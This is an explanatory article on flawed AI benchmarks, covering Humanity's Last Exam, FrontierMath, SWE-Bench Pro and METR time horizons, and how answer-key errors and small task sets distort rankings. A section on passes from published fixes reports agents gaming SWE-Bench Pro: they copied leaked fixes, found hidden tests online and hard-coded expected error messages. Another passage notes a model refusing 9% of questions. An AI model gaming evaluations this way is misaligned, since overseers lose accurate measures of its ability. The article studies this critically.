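The organisers replied in the *Nature* paper that their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%. When they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They argue for several reviewers per question, because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decisive fact, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. They add that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which a literature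 search may not confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

The case for several reviewers is convincing, but the appeal to laboratory experience is weaker, at least for a test meant to rank models. If outside experts cannot confirm an answer, a model may reach it by guessing or miss it despite sound reasoning. Even by the organisers' figure, nearly one in five of these questions is in dispute.

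Physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, used text-only questions with exact answers. Of the 99 that its researchers reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. They dropped 11 others during labelling, some because more than one answer was defensible. One of these, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

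### Correcting the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and worked solution, and several AI models attempted the question eight times to show where their answers consistently differed from the answer key. Two expert teams then independently proposed repairs to the flawed questions, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain.

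Three quarters of the exam wasn't necessarily wrong, since many revisions corrected only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, and others tidied up notation. Revisions that could affect a score, those to the problem or the answer, changed roughly 26% of the text questions. This estimate comes from GPT-5.2, which gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points on the text questions overall, and it holds if the model's scores on the other questions stayed about the same. Most of the other models' gains imply a similar share.

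| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
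| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the overall ranking unchanged, while the gaps between scores shifted. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. The faults had therefore lowered some models' scores more than others, which could decide the order of two closely matched models.

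HLE's organisers had also asked models to state their confidence in each answer, and reported that they were often confidently wrong. On the questions the team changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Some of its apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that had been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

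Higher scores alone do not prove that the corrections are right. AI models helped to find the disputed questions and suggest repairs, so scores would also rise if a repair replaced a correct but unusual answer with a popular mistake. One of the team's own examples, about speculative decoding, is debatable. In this technique, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of tiny numerical differences between the routines that graphics chips run. The corrected answer is always, which is right in theory. An engineer who has run the experiment might well prefer the original answer, which reflects the kind of practical knowledge that the organisers wanted to test.

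Qwen3-Max gained slightly less from the corrections than the average model, so there is no sign that Zhai and colleagues favoured their own company's system. The organisers have announced a corrected version of their own, HLE-Rolling, which they plan to update regularly with new questions and corrections. They expect researchers to switch to it as models approach the original's noise ceiling, the highest score that its faulty questions allow.

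### MMGist and items that every model fails

Even in tests that nobody filtered this way, faulty items collect among the questions that models fail. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, and gave them to 12 models from five companies. All 12 models failed the same 695 items. Manual checks found that 27.8% of those, about 193, were defective. Some had a wrong answer key, some were ambiguous, and others had a scoring program that could not recognise a correct answer in a different form, such as with different rounding.

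For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study that found wrong labels on an average of 3.3% of items across ten major benchmarks. That figure covers fewer kinds of defect, but it is so much lower that when every model fails a question, this is clearly a useful sign that the question may be defective.

Even so, checkers found no defect in more than 70% of the 695. These may be among the most valuable items in the pool, because they leave room for better models to score higher. Yuan and colleagues treated failure by every model as one of five reasons to examine an item more closely. Five AI models judged each suspicious item in two rounds of voting, and human experts reviewed those that a majority considered faulty. This process removed 1,569 items. The researchers had already removed items that models could solve without seeing the image and items that nearly every model solved. Together,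 these steps left 7,262 items.

The shorter test ranked 27 models almost exactly as the full pool had, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The paper reports that the shorter test distinguishes between the models 78% better. This figure overstates the improvement because it is based on the spread of the scores divided by their average. Removing easy items lowers the average, so the ratio would have risen even if the spread had stayed the same.

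### Scores in late 2026

In the 2025 preprint, the organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. Progress without tools was a little slower. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the text questions, with 40%, in the comparison that Zhai and colleagues published in February 2026. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's model card.

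In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compared four leading systems that could use tools such as web search. Vellum, a software company, reproduced Anthropic's scores for three of them, with and without tools.

| System | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 57.2% |

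If the scores cover all 2,500 questions, two independent scores near 60% must differ by about 2.7 points to reach conventional statistical significance. Without tools, Fable 5.1 leads both other Claude models by more than that, though only barely in the case of Fable 5, and the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 is too small to be significant. With tools, the three Claude models are within 1.4 points of each other, and their order could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question would probably detect smaller differences.

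Tools helped the weakest of the three models most. Opus 5 gained 7.0 points, Fable 5 gained 6.0 and Fable 5.1 gained 4.1. One likely reason is that a search engine gives every model the same obscure facts, which matters on questions like the one about hummingbirds. Another is that, as scores rise, a larger share of the remaining questions are ones no model can get right. If 15.4% of the exam's questions are faulty and models fail nearly all of them, faulty questions account for about 44% of Fable 5.1's failures with tools.

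GPT-6 Astra scored 6.4 points below Opus 5, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain. But the Claude scores in OpenAI's table are Anthropic's own, so the two companies probably did not test under identical conditions. Rules about web search matter especially, because the questions are public and people discuss them online. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked websites known to contain discussions of the exam, had another model search the transcripts for looked-up answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. A developer with looser rules could get a higher score from an equally able model. The ranking also depends on the subject. In the same table, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

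Refusals can distort the scores too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on HLE when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the exam, and refused 9% of the questions. If each refusal counted as a failure, the model correctly answered 58% of the questions it attempted, almost the same as its score in Anthropic's own test without tools. In that case, refusals alone could change a score by more than any gap between the three Claude models.

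Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that public leaderboards often mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only questions, and that many leave out systems with tools. A lead of 1 or 2 points between two companies' announcements is not good evidence of a real difference, but a lead of 5 points or more on HLE still is if one tester ran both systems on the same questions with the same tools.

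## FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro: what defective questions do to scores

If a test marks every correct solution wrong on 30% of its questions, even a perfect system can score at most 70%, which is the test's noise ceiling. Two systems that solve 95% and 85% of the other questions would score 66.5% and 59.5% on the whole test, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7.

The smaller gap is also much harder to detect. By the formula in the earlier worked example, telling these two systems apart takes about 67 items if every item is sound. With the defects it takes about 364, because the gap is smaller and scores in the sixties are noisier than scores in the nineties. Comparing the systems item by item reduces the number to about 98, because both systems fail every defective item and those items cancel out.

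Defects also make a system appear to have more left to learn than it does. The stronger system, with a score of 66.5%, appears to fail a third of the material, although it has mastered nearly all of it. Audits in mid-2026 found defects on this scale in two prominent tests, FrontierMath in mathematics and SWE-Bench Pro in programming.

### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians and released it in November 2024, when leading models solved under 2% of it. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes Tier 1 as about as hard as difficult undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 as suited to advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 as similar to the exploratory problems of an early doctorate. Epoch added Tier 4 in 2025. Most of the people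 who wrote its problems were professors and postdocs, who each spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem.

All but twelve of the problems are unpublished, so models cannot look up their answers. A model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. A program checks the result and awards one point or none. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

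OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the access had helped.

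Automatic checking marks answers consistently and with little effort, but nobody reads the model's argument, so a mistake in the problem or its answer key can go unnoticed for a long time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one such case among the public problems. Several models kept answering 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written, but the key held the answer to a slightly different question that the problem's author had meant to ask.

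### The audit of June 2026

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems were faulty. According to 量子位, OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, and Epoch began an independent audit. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. In May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

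The final figure was 42%. On 12 June, Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems, 123 in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 12 others, leaving 338 of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and reports that the models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher.

The scores on Tiers 1–3 allow a rough check of the noise-ceiling arithmetic. On the old version, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50.0%, according to OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 87.7%, according to LM Council, a leaderboard quoted in Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 82.5%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. If each model's success rate on the sound problems equaled its corrected score, both results imply an old noise ceiling of about 60%.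 Epoch changed or removed 43% of these problems, which would put the ceiling at 57% if every error blocked a correct answer. The gap between the two models also widened from 2.4 points to 5.2.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the models of the time could together solve at most 70% of the problems, however many attempts they made. They had already solved 57% at least once. Many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models were probably unsolvable.

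### How GPT-5.5 went from 35% to 73%

The most striking change was in GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score, which rose from 35.4% in OpenAI's launch table to 72.5% on LM Council. The old score corresponds to 17 correct answers on the 48 private problems. The new one fits 29 out of 40, which suggests that one of the 41 remaining private problems went unscored.

Removing bad problems explains little of the rise. All seven problems that Epoch removed from Tier 4 were private. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all seven, removing them would raise its score only from 17 out of 48 to 17 out of 41, a gain of about 6 percentage points.

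The twelve corrections could have raised GPT-5.5's score by as much as 29 points, but only if it had failed all twelve problems before and solved all twelve afterwards, which is unlikely. About 29 of the private problems needed no repair, and GPT-5.5 had solved at most 17 of those, or 59%. If it had solved the repaired problems at the same rate, its new score would also have been about 59%. This calculation fits GPT-5.4 Pro much better. It had solved 18 problems on the old version, which gives a predicted score of 62%, and it scored 58.5% on the new one.

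That leaves about 14 points of GPT-5.5's rise to explain. Epoch's pages for the two versions document no change in the run settings, listing the same prompt, tools and limits on time and length. But the old figure comes from OpenAI's announcement and the new one from a third-party leaderboard, so the two runs may have differed in some other way. Luck may also have contributed. GPT-5.4 solved 27% of the old Tier 4 in OpenAI's table, but when Epoch ran it ten more times, it solved 38% at least once, so it evidently could solve several problems on some attempts but not others. Removals contributed at most 6 points, corrections probably contributed more than any other cause, and a good run may account for much of the rest.

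### Forty-one problems

Tier 4 is too small for fine comparisons, even with its errors repaired. Each problem is worth 2.4 points. GPT-5.5's score of 72.5% has a standard error of 7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 86%. Two independent scores near 75% must differ by about 19 points for the difference to reach conventional statistical significance.

On Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 solved 36 problems (88%) and GPT-5.5 Pro solved 32 (78%). Digital Applied's article calls this a clear lead, but two equally good systems could easily differ by that much. In the only visible change of order, GPT-5.4 Pro went from one problem ahead of GPT-5.5 on the old version to about five behind on the new one, and neither gap is significant. These scores are therefore compatible with Epoch's statement that the rankings stayed similar, but Tier 4 has too few problems to reveal a modest change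 in order. The agreement on Tiers 1–3, which have 285 private problems, is better evidence.

### How tests reject working code

SWE-bench and its successors take their programming tasks from the history of real software projects. The model receives a project's code as it stood before a past change, with a description of the bug or missing feature, and must write the change itself. Hidden tests, which serve as the answer key, then run the model's code. The project's own developers usually wrote those tests to check their own solution, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well.

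Suppose a task asks for a way to export a report as a spreadsheet. The original developer called the new function `export_xlsx`, and the hidden tests call it by that name, which isn't in the task description. A model that writes a working function called `save_as_spreadsheet` fails every test. Working code can also fail for reasons unrelated to the tests, such as the machine running out of memory.

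OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks when it published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports that at least 59.4% of 138 audited tasks that models often failed had tests that reject working code. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), the causes included tests that required specific function names the description omitted (35.5% of the audited tasks) and tests that checked for unrelated features (18.8%).

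Faulty items are concentrated among those that models fail, as in Humanity's Last Exam, so that share does not apply to the whole set. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500, which puts the noise ceiling at about 84% if no correct solution passes them. The best score was 3 points below that. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the published fixes exactly, which indicates that those fixes were in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

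### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, with 731 in its public set. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test as well and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* in July 2026.

An automatic filter checked each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents explored the project's code, ran the tests and examined how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers assessed each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.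 Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

The defects fell into four groups:

- **Overly strict tests** insist on details of the solution that the description never mentions, as in the spreadsheet example.
- **Underspecified descriptions** leave out something the tests require and a reader could not reasonably infer.
- **Misleading descriptions** point towards behaviour that the tests reject.
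- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Low-coverage tests raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass, while the other defects lower scores. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the whole benchmark and the agent review chose for 4.1%. An incomplete fix that passes is easy to miss because it looks like an ordinary success.

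A 30% defect rate implies a noise ceiling of 70%, yet the best system had already scored 80.3%. This is partly because low-coverage tests still pass correct solutions. Not counting those tasks as defective lowers the defect rate to about 23% by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers', which raises the ceiling to between 75% and 77%. The best score is still higher, so models must have passed some tasks on which a sound solution, written from the description alone, would normally fail. A model might guess a required name from the style of the surrounding code. It might also remember the original fix or find a copy, which would pass even the strictest test because the developers wrote the test for that fix.

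So 70% is only a rough limit. Above it, a higher score may come from better programming or from better guessing and recall, and the total does not distinguish them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than six months after making it.

### Passes that came from the published fix

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measured how often models retrieved the known answer to a task. The study comes from Cursor, which makes AI programming tools and sells its own model, Composer 2.5, in competition with the others it tested. An AI agent read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's attempts at all 731 tasks, without knowing which had passed, and judged that the model had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful ones.

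In 57% of all transcripts, the model found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history, which still contained the later fix. One agent found a web page that displayed the hidden tests. Another obtained the test files and wrote the expected error message into its code.

Cursor then reran the test with the history deleted and internet access blocked, except to an approved list of sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

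The 63% figure overstates how much copying raised Opus 4.8 Max's score. It corresponds to about 55 points of the model's 87.1% score, but the score fell only 14 points when access was closed. The model could apparently have solved about three quarters of the copied tasks without the published fix, though copying was easier. Some of the 14-point drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. The drop is still firmer evidence than the 63% figure, which depends on an AI agent's reading of the transcripts.

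Cursor's commercial interest does not seem to have biased the results in favor of its own model, whose score dropped the most on SWE-Bench Pro. That interest matters more when considering Jain's preferred remedy, tests built from private code, because Jain's example is Cursor's own CursorBench. Private code removes this particular leak, but outsiders cannot check such a test for the defects that OpenAI found.

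### When defects change the ranking

Suppose a share d of the items is defective. If a system passes a share t of the sound items and a share r of the defective ones, then

score = (1 − d)t + dr

If every system passes defective items at the same rate r, the defects shrink the gaps between scores but don't change the ranking. The ranking reverses if the weaker system's advantage on the defective items, counted in items, is larger than its deficit on the sound ones. If 30% of items are defective, a system with a 10-point lead on the sound items stays ahead unless the weaker system's pass rate on the defective items is at least about 23 points higher. A 2-point lead disappears if that difference is 5 points.

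FrontierMath's errors mostly compressed the scores. Nobody can look up the key to an unpublished problem, and a wrong key is usually a number that no sensible argument produces, so r was probably close to zero for every model. Leaked fixes affect models much less evenly, because r then depends on how persistently a system searches. Jain's study of SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, shows how much this can matter. It ran 18 combinations of model and effort setting, first with access open and then with it closed.

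| System (effort setting) | Open access | Closed access | Rank, open | Rank, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.3% | 74.2% | 18 | 15 |

Many of the systems in the middle are within a point of each other, so a move of two or three places means little. But Composer 2.5 fell from the middle of the table to last place, and from 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than 4 behind. The leader stayed first by a much smaller margin. On SWE-Bench Pro, closing access instead widened the gap between Opus 4.8 Max and Composer 2.5, from 12 points to 19. Readers could not have predicted either change from the open scores alone.

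### Both tests in late 2026

SWE-Bench Pro is no longer a trusted measure of the best systems, and OpenAI's September table of coding results for GPT-6 Astra omits it. A cleaned version with access closed would still have around 480 to 530 tasks, enough to detect gaps of 5 or 6 points between mid-range systems. It would probably be too easy for the strongest models, because Opus 4.8 Max already scores 73.0% on the uncleaned test with access closed, close to the estimated ceiling of 75% to 77%. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing, which would have no published fixes for models to find.

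Correcting FrontierMath made its scores meaningful just as models were coming close to solving all of Tier 4. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, including the last one that no earlier model had solved. 量子位 reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in Epoch's own run later that month.

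Even Astra's 10-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 is a difference of only four problems, 40 to 36. If Fable 5.1 also failed the one problem Astra missed, those four are the only ones on which their results differed. When two equally good systems differ on four problems, one or the other will solve all four one time in eight.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a new test of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The test therefore has no answer key that could contain errors, though a mistake in translating a question into Lean could still make that question defective. Astra solved 2 of the 68, which is not significantly better than solving none, so scores on the test start near the bottom of the scale.

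## METR's time horizons: too few tasks at the top of the range

A test can have too few hard items even when no system scores close to 100%. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, reports each AI model's result as a length of time instead of a percentage. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work, since the model usually works much faster than the person.

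In item response theory terms, the time a task takes a person stands in for its difficulty, and a model's time horizon stands in for its ability. This puts models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale, which no ordinary percentage score could do. But the longest tasks take a person only about 30 hours, and by early 2026 the best models could solve some of the hardest tasks, so estimates of these models' horizons became very uncertain.

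### How METR calculates a horizon

The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks.
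2. The model attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. People review attempts that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's observed results most likely, and gives each task in a large family less weight. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

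horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly what METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply. The curve predicts 98% success on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task and 50% on a twelve-hour task. The 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^1.67, or about 1.2 hours. On a 30-hour task, the curve still predicts 37% success. The set therefore has no tasks that this model should nearly always fail, and such tasks are needed to show the limit of its ability.

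METR calculates a 95% interval by resampling. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts within each task. It refits the curve to the new sample and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. If a model fails only a few of the long tasks, some samples contain hardly any of those failures, and the curve then crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the set.

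Running the model more times on each task does little to narrow the interval, because the model usually passes every attempt at a task or fails every one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures. That figure would have been only about 60% if the attempts had been independent and had the chances of success that the curve predicts. METR needs more tasks to narrow the interval substantially.

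### Intervals at the ceiling

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number estimated to take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that this lowered the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

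The improvement did not last long. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded set as nearly saturated. The first five rows of the table are the January estimates, and the last two date from after a correction METR made in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
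| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

The upper limits of 66 and 55 hours are well beyond the longest task in the set, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

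The March correction removed a mistaken penalty on steep slopes from the fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the strongest models' 50% horizons. Removing it lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12, a small change compared with the effect of the choice of tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's Joel Becker told him adding or removing a single task could have moved the 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and warns that it is very hard to tell different levels of capability apart in this range.

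### Why failing an easy task can raise the estimate

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its results depend on choices like these. In it, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

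The cause is the slope. Here are the curve from the earlier example and a steeper one that matches the edited results:

| Task length | Shallow curve (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Steep curve (h = 9 hours, β = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

A failure on a one-minute task is nearly eight times as likely under the shallow curve as under the steep one. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the fitting procedure heavily penalises a curve under which such failures are almost impossible, so a few of them are enough to produce a shallower fit. The curve must still match the success rates on tasks of a few hours, where data is plentiful, so it tilts around that region. Predicted success falls on shorter tasks and rises on longer ones, which moves the point where the curve crosses 50% to a longer time.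 Many tasks of 50 or 100 hours would hold down the predictions for long tasks, but METR has none.

A model's measured horizon could therefore fall by hours because the model became more reliable at easy tasks. Among the models METR checked, the edit substantially lowered the horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model nearest the top of the range. This fault is serious when the measure is used to rank the strongest models, but minor for the long-term trend.

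METR tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Across these, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35% for recent models. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model, one of the simplest alternatives, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. It puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. With a shared slope, a better result on any task can only raise a model's horizon, so the paradox disappears. That seems reason enough to prefer this curve for comparing models, even apart from its better predictions.

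### Five public tasks and some noisy stopwatches

About 15% of the tasks are public, so METR also calculated horizons from the private tasks alone. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

A handful of tasks account for the drop. Opus 4.5 failed at least once on six public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did much better on five of them. Four of the five came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks. On one, which involves training a small chat model, the success rate went from 0% to 100%.

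METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the answers, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR concludes that the scores are probably genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. If so, the 12-hour and 7-hour figures come from two reasonable sets of tasks, and neither is the correct one. The difference between them is about as large as Opus 4.5's entire horizon.

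The human times are another weak point. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have been overestimated, just as the candidates with the highest exam marks are more likely to have been lucky. This raises the horizons of the models that can solve those tasks.

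METR estimated the size of this effect in two ways. First, it treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Second, it added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes on all the tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the private ones. The second method extrapolates beyond the available data, and METR says it cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. All these corrections overlap, so they should not be added together, but nearly all of them lower the horizons.

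### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, and let each task be easier or harder for models than its human time suggests.

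The line is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. On all twelve measures, the new fit predicted results on unseen task families better than a shared-slope version of METR's curve did.

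Most of that improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so better statistics do not make up for the shortage of long tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore show models' relative ability more reliably than it shows their time horizons in hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line could bend again beyond 30 hours, which a method that assumes a straight line would not detect.

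### Longer tasks and the cost of timing people

Writing longer tasks would address the shortage, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Tasks in the current set typically had about four human attempts each. With four attempts each, twenty 160-hour tasks would cost at least $640,000, even if every attempt succeeded. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

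METR published its next round of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the old set. Longer tasks extend the range the test can measure, but because their human times are estimated, task lengths are again noisy at the top of the range, where noise does the most harm.

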